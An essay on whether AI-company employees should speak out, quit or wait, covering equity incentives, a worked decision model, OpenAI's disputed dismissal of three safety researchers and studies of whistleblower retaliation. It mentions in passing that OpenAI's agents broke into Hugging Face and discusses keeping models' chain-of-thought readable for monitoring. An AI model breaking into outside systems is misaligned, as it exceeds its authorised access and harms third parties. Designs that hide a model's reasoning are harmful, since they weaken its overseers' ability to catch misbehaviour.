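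Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants AI workers to object loudly inside their companies and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He argues that this works partly because companies fear losing the people they need. One of his examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately. The draft would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington, and it would have stripped the states of several powers over AI. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin thought the change too small and urged employees to keep pressing.

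The episode shows that Anthropic responds to criticism, but the criticism he describes was public, so the episode is weak evidence that someone has to work at the company to have an effect. People also tend to overestimate how much they influence their colleagues and underestimate how much their colleagues influence them. An employee who stays to have influence should be able to name a decision that went differently because of them. If they can't name one after a year or two, influence has become an excuse for staying.

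Finally, a worker can donate money. A few million dollars would pay for lawyers, journalists or political campaigns for years. One possible recipient is the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (an American political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The news site Common Dreams quotes a description of the alliance's members as workers, organisers, policy experts and ordinary people who do not want a few billionaires to control AI. The alliance's executive director, Shaunna Thomas, has called for better protection of AI company insiders who raise the alarm.

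The group is an example of what AI wealth could fund, but Common Dreams does not identify its founders or donors, so the article is not evidence that AI staff already fund it. Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission, although a donor can be another organisation that does not disclose its own. Those filings are worth checking before staying at an AI company to fund such a group.

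The best reply to the donation argument is that many rich people can fund a campaign against reckless AI development, but very few people can describe first-hand what happens inside Anthropic. This reply is weaker for employees who have nothing new to reveal, or whose confidentiality agreements would keep them from revealing what they know.

### The case for speaking or leaving now

Equity gives employees a reason to believe their employer is behaving well. A safety researcher who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release may wipe out much of their own wealth, and the evidence is usually ambiguous enough to allow a more comfortable conclusion.

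Some employees with equity reply that they never think about their shares when they argue for expensive safety measures, and that friends and colleagues shape their views far more than money does. Others reply that employees who hold shares may persuade colleagues more easily, because they can say that they stand to lose money too. The first reply is not very reassuring, because people often fail to notice their own biases. And if colleagues do influence them more than money does, staying longer increases that influence as well as their equity.

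Spending tends to rise with pay. Suppose a researcher has $400,000 and spends $10,000 a month, so her savings would last forty months. Two years later she has $600,000, but she has bought a bigger house and spends $20,000 a month. Her savings would now last only thirty months, though she has $200,000 more. Because people can control their spending, those who know about this problem can avoid it more easily than they can avoid the pull of equity.

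A warning can also come too late. If Coxon's grant ran for four years from May 2026, it would have finished vesting in May 2030. He wrote that AI's builders fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a few months earlier. Nobody with that fear can sensibly wait for the whole grant. The case for waiting is that such forecasts may be wrong and a better time to speak may come. Politicians and journalists would listen more closely to an insider after a serious accident, but by then they may have stopped listening to someone who had already predicted disaster several times.

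Automation could weaken the staff's leverage by making the company less dependent on their work. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI systems improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't. If it succeeds, it may be able to ignore a walkout that would have stopped it in 2026.

The evidence from pay suggests the opposite. *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* (Jacobs) reports that in 2025 OpenAI expected its stock-based pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030, so it was not planning for researchers to become cheap. The few people who supervise automated research might even become more important for a while. But companies can revise a forecast quickly, and staff who lose their bargaining power to machines are unlikely to get it back. For workers whose main hope is to act together,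 that risk is probably the best reason not to wait.

### A worked decision

Consider an invented safety researcher who could publish a warning now or in a year. Let V0 be the value of the warning now, V1 its value in a year, and q the chance that she still can and will speak in time. Waiting serves the warning only if

q × V1 > V0.

If q is 0.6, the later warning has to be worth about 1.67 times as much as the present one (1 / 0.6).

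She sets V0 at 100. She estimates a 0.8 chance that she will still be able to give a useful warning in a year, since the company might dismiss her or the warning might come too late. If she is still able to, she estimates a 0.75 chance that she will still be willing, since she will have more shares and closer friends at work, which could make her reluctant. Multiplying the two gives a q of 0.6.

For V1 she starts at 100. She adds 50 because a promotion would give her better evidence and a more impressive title, and 20 because she could pay a lawyer to tell her how much she may reveal. She subtracts 20 because other people may have said the same things by then, and 10 because some readers will distrust a critic who got rich first, for a total of 140.

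| | Waits a year | Waits a year with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she still can | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that she still will | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| q | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Value of the later warning (V1) | 140 | 140 |
| **q × V1** | **84** | **101** |
| Value of speaking now (V0) | 100 | 100 |

Without safeguards, she should speak now. If she can raise her chance of still being willing to speak later to 0.9, for example by promising a friend that she will do it by a certain date, waiting scores one point higher. That difference is meaningless when every number is a guess, but the exercise is useful because it shows that the guess about her future willingness matters most.

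The longer she waits, the more the warning has to gain in value. If she postpones for a second year at the same odds, q falls to 0.36 and the warning has to be worth 2.8 times as much. Over two months, q would be about 0.92 and the warning would need to be worth only 9 per cent more. On those odds, Coxon would have risked little by staying until his first shares vested. But waiting might not have made his warning any more valuable, since he could no longer have said that he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

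The test leaves out the work she does while she waits. If a year of her safety research is worth more than 16 points to the public, it covers the gap between 84 and 100, and she should stay. A pretraining researcher who believes, as Coxon did, that more capable models are the danger would have to count a year's work as a harm to the public.

It also leaves out her own financial security, a separate and legitimate aim. Suppose she has $60,000, spends $10,000 a month, expects a legal bill of $50,000 and thinks she will need six months to find work. After the bill, her savings would last one month. She needs another $50,000, which she could save in less than seven months at $8,000 a month. This shortfall is a good reason to wait, even if the warning loses value in the meantime. The wait also has an end date, unlike waiting "until I am financially independent". A free lawyer, like the one who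 represented Kokotajlo, would remove the need to wait, because her $60,000 would then last six months.

### Middle courses

Workers can prepare to leave while they are still employed. The simplest way is to live well below their pay and keep the difference in cash, so that a bonus extends how long they could go without a salary instead of raising their living costs. Friends outside the company also help, since people whose whole social life depends on their job have more to lose by criticising it.

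Employees depend less on the share price if they sell shares whenever the company allows it, and less still if they give shares away. Some OpenAI employees who took part in the October 2025 sale put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that commit money to charity and give the donor an immediate tax deduction. One Anthropic employee has described a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity.

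A pledge removes the temptation to spend the money, but the donor may still be biased by wanting a high share price for the charity's sake. The pledge also can't be undone in an emergency. Money in a donor-advised fund cannot pay the donor's rent or legal bills or go to a super PAC such as the Guardrails Alliance. Workers who want to be free to speak should therefore set aside enough for living and legal expenses before they pledge anything. Safety staff could also ask for cash instead of shares, an option discussed in a later section.

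Workers can also speak publicly while staying, as Hubinger did. This suits senior people best, because dismissing them would embarrass the company. A junior researcher could start with a signed internal memo, which is a less risky way to test how the company treats criticism.

A worker can guard against gradually losing her willingness to leave by writing down the conditions under which she would resign. The researcher might write that she will resign if the company releases a model that has failed its own published safety tests, or if it ends its outside assessments. She should date the list and give a copy to someone outside the company who will hold her to it. Conditions about broken promises would not have covered Coxon, though, because he had not seen Anthropic break any. She should therefore also set a regular date, perhaps every six months, to ask herself whether she would accept the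 job knowing what she now knows.

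## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for raising safety concerns and working with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute, so the researchers' former colleagues have to decide what they can safely say without knowing who is right.

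### The leak inquiry

The dispute began with a disagreement about how to monitor AI models. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to check for misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to keep this kind of monitoring possible. By summer 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

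*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

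Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for a different reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let METR investigate, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The investigators worked from OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak was their main technical contact, and he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He complained internally that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders.

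On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security team called in several employees, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' chats with him. The phones showed that some of the three had set those messages to disappear.

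A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out. Free Press Journal dates the firings to 1 October, the day the *Journal* broke the story.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within the company's working norms. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, honour its promise to bring in outside auditors and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also quotes a request for clear rules on such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

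OpenAI's research leaders replied on X the next day, in a note that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. In a staff memo, OpenAI had already said it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

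The two accounts differ on nearly every point that matters:

| | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Safety advocacy and work with outside evaluators | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
| Contact with outsiders | They never shared confidential information outside the company | They mishandled information, and not only in their work with METR |
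| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | The company had no problem with her access itself |
| Explanation given | Brief, oral and different for each person | Individual employment matters are generally private |

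The dispute about email concerns only Wang. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting. In a post on X reported by Financial Express, she said that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but that it had not done so and the messages still appeared in her phone's mail app.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation, that the three had raised safety concerns, and that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The public still does not know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled or who received it. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies being its source.

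Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman about the dismissals in a letter of 29 October. As Constantin reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members cannot force a company to answer, and it is unclear whether OpenAI did.

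The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but in November OpenAI signed assessment agreements with METR and three other groups. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment covers only misbehaviour in one large training run. All three researchers called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

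### What the dismissals may have cost them

The *Journal*'s account mentions no lawsuit and does not say what happened to the researchers' equity. Balesni and Korbak had worked at OpenAI for less than two years, so under ordinary four-year grants, most of their shares would not have vested. Whether they keep the vested ones depends on OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel former employees' shares.

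They also lost the chance to prepare. A researcher who plans to resign can first save money, wait for a vesting date and consult a lawyer. One who is dismissed a week after the company looks through her phone has time for very little of this. So even a critic who intends to keep her job needs savings.

### Why it is hard to prove retaliation

In most of the United States, including California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, employment is "at will". An employer can dismiss someone at any time for any lawful reason, or for no reason, and usually does not have to explain why. A worker who sues for retaliation must show that the employer acted from an unlawful motive, and how much the worker must prove depends on the statute.

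OpenAI may have found real violations and also been glad to lose three persistent critics. It would help to know whether it would have dismissed a quieter researcher for the same conduct. The investigators questioned other employees, so a comparison may be possible. The researchers' account would look much stronger if some of those employees had also used Signal to talk to outside researchers and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's would look much stronger if nobody else had done anything similar. OpenAI holds the records needed to check this and has not published them.

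The disappearing messages might have shown whether Korbak and Balesni gave away anything secret and, if so, how much. Deleting messages automatically is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it leaves an honest employee with less evidence to show an investigator.

The researchers' duties could also conflict with their duty of confidentiality. Korbak could hardly help METR understand the Hugging Face attack without discussing how OpenAI's systems worked. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. OpenAI calls the policies "clear". Both descriptions could be accurate if the written policy was strict but everyday practice was looser. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' defence that they acted "within the working norms of the time",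 which is consistent with this explanation.

Anthropic has since set a clearer rule for sharing information. When it agreed to give METR staff access similar to that of its employees, it told its own staff to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. A similar rule at OpenAI would not have prevented every dispute, but both sides could have cited it.

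OpenAI gave its reasons orally. Korbak says it put nothing in writing and gave no details of what he had said or when. An employer whose explanation keeps changing looks less credible in court, but a change is hard to prove if the first explanation was not recorded. OpenAI reportedly told Wang that the problem was her repeated access to the executive's email, and later told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have changed its explanation, or it may have objected to something she did with the access.

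Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person, although OpenAI fired all three at the same moment. The weakness of the reasons is stronger evidence of a pretext than the differences between them. One investigation that searched three phones could easily have found three different violations, and a company would then have good reason to act on all of them at once, before anyone could warn the others. But if OpenAI had found something serious, it could have told the three what it was in private without revealing any secret to the public, and their accounts suggest that it did not tell them.

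OpenAI had grounds to worry about leaks. Some staff had warned since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 that the company's controls were too lax to keep out foreign governments, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The leak inquiry fits a wider effort to tighten security. But the lax controls also let anyone with access to the code see the technical details of many projects, so a large number of people could have told The Information about Astra.

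### Earlier disputed dismissals

After another internal investigation, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Both had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people.

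Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, he had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He says OpenAI told him explicitly why it was firing him, so he had a specific charge to answer. thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after Aschenbrenner gave his account. Later reports of lax security suggest that his memo described a real problem, but they do not show that OpenAI fired him for it.

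In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee because of his sex, which she denied. Her case does not involve confidential information, and it is even harder for an outsider to judge because the evidence is how two colleagues behaved towards each other.

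In a lawsuit filed in California on 9 June 2026, a former xAI engineer claims that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Berg (2026). Berg's summary gives only the engineer's side, and a claim in a lawsuit is no more reliable than a post on X until someone tests it. If the case goes far enough, the engineer's lawyers can test his claim by demanding internal messages and questioning managers under oath, which the three OpenAI researchers can't do by publishing a letter. But a lawsuit takes money and time, and many such cases end in a confidential settlement without the public learning more.

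These cases do not establish that OpenAI or xAI retaliates against critics. People who raise concerns sometimes break rules too, and the public hears about disputed dismissals far more often than about critics who keep their jobs. The next section discusses larger studies of how often employers punish whistleblowers.

### What colleagues learn

OpenAI's staff don't know whether the three leaked secrets or were punished for their views, so the cautious course is to avoid both criticism and outside evaluators. If they knew that the three had leaked secrets, they could keep criticising the company and take more care with confidential material. If they knew that OpenAI had punished the three for their views, they could organise, leave or keep quiet. Staff caution would also harm OpenAI if it sincerely wants its researchers to work with outside evaluators, as its statement says.

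A vague statement from the company barely helps employees judge whether a dismissal was for a genuine leak or was retaliation. Suppose an employee thinks the two are equally likely. She expects a company to be vague in eight out of ten genuine leak cases, to protect privacy and secrets, and in nine out of ten cases of retaliation. After reading a vague statement, she should raise her estimate of retaliation only from 50 to 53 per cent.

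Even so, a researcher's expected loss from speaking may rise sharply. The hypothetical researcher in the first section would lose $2.15 million in equity and pay if OpenAI dismissed her. If she once thought she had a 1 in 100 chance of being dismissed for talking frankly to an auditor, her expected loss was $21,500. If she now thinks the chance is 1 in 20, it is $107,500, though her contract has not changed.

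It is harder to establish whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties, but this is second-hand and comes from someone with a stake in the dispute. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, warned staff at AI companies that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Her warning shows how a former employee interpreted the dismissals, but it is little evidence of how current employees behave. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had made no public comment. They may be frightened, but they may also believe the company or not know what happened.

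The complaint is older than these dismissals. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Yet in 2026 Balesni wrote publicly, while employed at OpenAI, that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Their posts are good evidence that OpenAI tolerated harsh criticism for a time, but since the dismissals, a colleague would have those posts in mind when deciding whether to write something similar.

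Staff can also stop raising concerns because nobody acts on them. According to the House Democrats, who cited the *New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI punished the two employees, but their colleagues could reasonably have concluded that warning executives was not worth the effort.

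Better evidence would come from an anonymous staff survey, or from a count of internal safety reports before and after October. The outside assessors could also learn something, since OpenAI has agreed to let them talk to its researchers. However, Apollo Research, one of the four groups, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

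## What a study of past whistleblowers found

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether it punished Wang, Korbak and Balesni for their views. In studies of earlier whistleblowers, the share who suffered retaliation ranges from 57 to 82 per cent. These studies also contain some of the best evidence on whether money makes people more willing to speak.

### Thirty well-known cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, Wikipedia's and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Almost three-quarters happened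 in the United States.

Beri usually spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as the person's age, position, motives and later career. Where the sources were unclear, the paper gives a range. For example, 17 of the 30 certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is 57 to 67 per cent.

The typical whistleblower in the study was a man in his mid-forties with a mid-level or executive job in a large organisation. At least half had a postgraduate degree. In these respects the whistleblowers were much more like frontier researchers than data labellers. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent had gone outside by their last report.

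The sample cannot show how often whistleblowing works, because Beri and Baker included only people whose reports had some effect. People whose reports achieved nothing rarely appear on lists of famous whistleblowers.

### How often employers retaliated

Between 20 and 30 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample unjustly lost their jobs, and between 27 and 37 per cent suffered harassment. Four received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, went to prison for leaking classified documents, a risk that few AI researchers run. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

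Famous cases may be unusually dramatic, so it helps to compare them with a sample of frauds that weren't chosen for their whistleblowers. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, all of which had led to shareholder lawsuits. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each to identify who exposed it. Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, more than any other group, while auditors exposed 16 and the SEC ten.

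Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties. This figure is hard to interpret because it rests on only 17 cases and includes Carl Vogel, a new chief executive who made his company admit its problems, resigned and was running another company within a year. It also includes a HealthSouth vice president who went to prison for his own part in the fraud.

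A much larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), covered about 1,600 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. This US law lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Only 21 per cent of the cases involved no retaliation, but this figure comes from the employees' own court papers, and people suing an employer have a reason to describe it as vindictive.

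| | Beri and Baker | Dyck and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was counted | 30 famous whistleblowers | 17 named employees who exposed fraud | Employees who sued over fraud against the government |
| Any retaliation | 57–67% | 82%, including all who quit under pressure | 79% |
| Dismissal | 20–30% | No separate figure | More than a third |
| Main source | Interviews and news reports | News reports | The employees' lawsuits |

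Most of the people counted in these studies had accused their employer of something serious, often in public or in court, so the figures don't measure an AI worker's chance of being fired for complaining to a manager. The hypothetical researcher in the first section put her risk from an internal complaint at one in ten, and she has little reason to change that estimate based on these studies. If she were planning to take evidence of fraud to a regulator, an estimate of around one in three would be easier to defend.

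### What whistleblowers earned afterwards

Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers through public records. They compared each one with a coworker of the same sex and a similar age who had held a similar job. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss.

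The study estimated income from the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. Somebody who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would therefore show no loss. The online career profiles of 89 of the whistleblowers support the view that most recovered. These 89 found new work within about a year on average, and 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as the old one, though 35 per cent changed industry. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep an online profile.

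The hypothetical researcher earns $300,000, so an 8.6 per cent loss would be about $26,000 a year. At that rate, she would take more than 75 years to lose as much as the $2 million in equity she forfeits by leaving. Few of the people in these studies had anything close to that at stake, so the studies probably underestimate what a frontier researcher loses. They may be more accurate for engineers at ordinary companies.

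### Conscience and the problem of self-report

Beri and Baker judged that at least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers they studied (87 per cent) acted partly for moral reasons, a result they call surprising. If it holds for AI workers, some will speak out even when they stand to lose a great deal.

Accounts of whistleblowers' motives may be biased, because whistleblowers may want to look noble and journalists may like to write about heroes. Beri and Baker say they addressed this by comparing several accounts of each case, considering what each person stood to gain, and looking at colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing but kept quiet. They also published their evidence for each judgement about motives so that other researchers can check it.

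These precautions reduce the bias but can't rule it out. The preferred sources were still interviews with the whistleblowers themselves, and Beri built the dataset alone, whereas Dyck and colleagues had at least two people classify each fraud independently. The standard for counting a whistleblower as morally motivated was also low, since one moral reason among several was enough. None of the 30 clearly failed to meet it, though four cases were uncertain. At least ten of the 30 also had a grudge, and the share who acted for moral reasons alone could be from 7 to 37 per cent.

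Beri and Baker find support in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010). The whistleblowers in that study gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they had filed lawsuits that could make them rich. But they were describing themselves too, so their answers cannot settle whether whistleblowers describe themselves honestly. What people did is better evidence. Most of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers had no prospect of a reward and many damaged their careers, so greed is a poor explanation, but we still can't tell how much they acted from conscience and how much from anger.

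### What rewards change

Money was a motive in eight of the 30 cases. But only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so this figure is weak evidence of how many would come forward if rewards were common. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was the only one who might have acted for money alone.

Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries because healthcare companies receive a lot of government money, which gives their employees a better chance of a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 per cent) but only 19 of the 135 frauds elsewhere (14 per cent). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers. Rewards also did not seem to encourage baseless accusations, since a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits were frivolous in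 healthcare than in other industries.

The healthcare figure is based on only seven cases, and if three of them had come to light in some other way, it would have been 24 per cent. Differences in who else was looking for fraud explain little of the gap between healthcare and other industries. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and the SEC exposed 32 of the frauds outside healthcare and none within it, but leaving out those 32 raises the employees' share outside healthcare only from 14 to 18 per cent.

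Legal protection without a reward had no visible effect in the same data. After a 2002 law gave employees of listed companies more protection from dismissal, the share of exposed frauds that employees revealed fell from 18 to 13 per cent, though only five of the employee cases came after the change.

Three appeals-court rulings provide a cleaner test because they made False Claims Act rewards more attractive in some parts of the United States and left them unchanged in others. Dey and colleagues found that courts in the affected areas then received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits and that more of the suits ended in a settlement, which suggests the extra cases were not weak. Employees were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first. The effect is modest, but the rulings only improved an existing reward, and introducing a new one might do more.

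The value of a reward depends heavily on who receives it. Dey and colleagues put the expected payment at about $140,000, which would cover more than twenty years of the average income loss they found. It would replace only 7 per cent of the invented researcher's forfeited equity, but it equals almost 39 years of the invented labeller's pay. The $140,000 is also an average, and individual results vary widely. In the sample of Dyck and colleagues, three False Claims Act cases brought rewards, one of $70 million and two of $35 million that named the same man. A fourth suit, which the government did not join, failed.

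The three successful cases also took between five and ten years, so the prospect of a reward doesn't help someone with one month's savings, like the invented labeller. And if the reward is a share of a fine, whistleblowers get nothing when the danger breaks no law, as with many of the risks that AI researchers worry about.

### The people who stayed silent

All these studies start with people who spoke out. That makes it very hard to learn from them whether money decides who speaks, because doing so requires a comparison with people who stayed silent.

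A researcher who studies only people who reported a danger cannot tell whether having savings made them more likely to report it. Suppose 100 employees learn of the same danger and ten report it, and six of those ten have a year's savings. If 60 of the 100 employees have a year's savings, then 10 per cent of people report the danger whether or not they have savings. If only 20 have them, then 30 per cent of people with savings report it and 5 per cent of the others do, so people with savings are six times as likely to report. The finding that famous whistleblowers tend to be educated and successful has the same weakness, because educated and successful people may just be the ones who learn about serious wrongdoing.

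Beri and Baker acknowledge the gap and tried to record what whistleblowers' silent colleagues had faced, but the information was too patchy to publish separately. Those who did speak feared retaliation in at least 43 per cent of cases and doubted that anyone would act on their report in at least 40 per cent. People who stayed silent may have had stronger fears and doubts.

Missing cases also distort the estimates of retaliation. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who speak out presumably expect to gain more than they lose, so the average employee would probably suffer more than these whistleblowers did. But lists of famous cases also leave out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, which makes the estimates too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

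A count of dismissals would miss some retaliation. *Call on AI companies*, an online appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A researcher who stops getting interesting projects may never be able to prove it was retaliation.

### AI insiders, named and anonymous

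The evidence from AI and technology companies is mostly individual stories. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises insiders, has published histories of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures, chosen from more than 70 cases. It relied on public sources and invited the whistleblowers to comment, but it did not contact the companies, so the histories may favour the employees.

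The six are Kokotajlo, Frances Haugen of Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla and Shane Jones of Microsoft. When AIWI announced the histories, it said the six had used internal channels first. But its own summaries show this for only four of them and list Haugen and Kokotajlo as having gone directly to the public and regulators.

The six fared differently. Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million but kept it. Poulson resigned after spending about a month asking Google about a censored search engine for China. Gebru lost her job after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of language models. AIWI says she was pushed out, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jones told regulators that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and he still works at the company. Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla,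 won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but has not found another job. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability.

AIWI says all six cases had some effect on the company involved. But it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that nobody noticed would have been hard to include.

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a shift towards anonymous disclosure through journalists. It lists 16 such disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over almost a decade. Most were about OpenAI or xAI. The sources included more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers, who told Business Insider about users' requests for child sexual abuse material.

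This is weak evidence of a trend. AIWI published only six named cases out of a much larger collection, and it gives no count of anonymous disclosures in earlier years. Some of the 16 also fit the term "whistleblowing" only loosely. One is a report that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project was behind schedule, and another relies partly on charity leaders who complained about OpenAI under their own names. Since then, Coxon and the three dismissed OpenAI researchers have all spoken publicly.

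Anonymous disclosure appears to be common, though it may not be new. Only 13 per cent of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, but 37 per cent of the employee cases Dyck and colleagues studied involved someone who concealed their identity. Anonymous sources can also change what a company does. After an unnamed Meta employee revealed a policy document that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it.

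An anonymous source keeps her salary and her shares keep vesting unless the company identifies her. AIWI cites a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news articles with internal messages and documents to find who had access to leaked information. Two of the four people who sought anonymity in Beri and Baker's sample eventually lost it. If the company identifies a source privately, she can lose as much as a named critic without the public support that all six named whistleblowers received.

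## Two staff letters, at OpenAI in 2023 and across the industry in 2026

Besides staying anonymous, workers can protect themselves by acting in large numbers. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of competing companies signed a letter asking the US government to help prepare a way to slow AI development. Most signatories of each letter had little to lose by signing, so the letters are a poor guide to how many workers would join a protest that put their jobs at risk.

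### OpenAI's staff against its board

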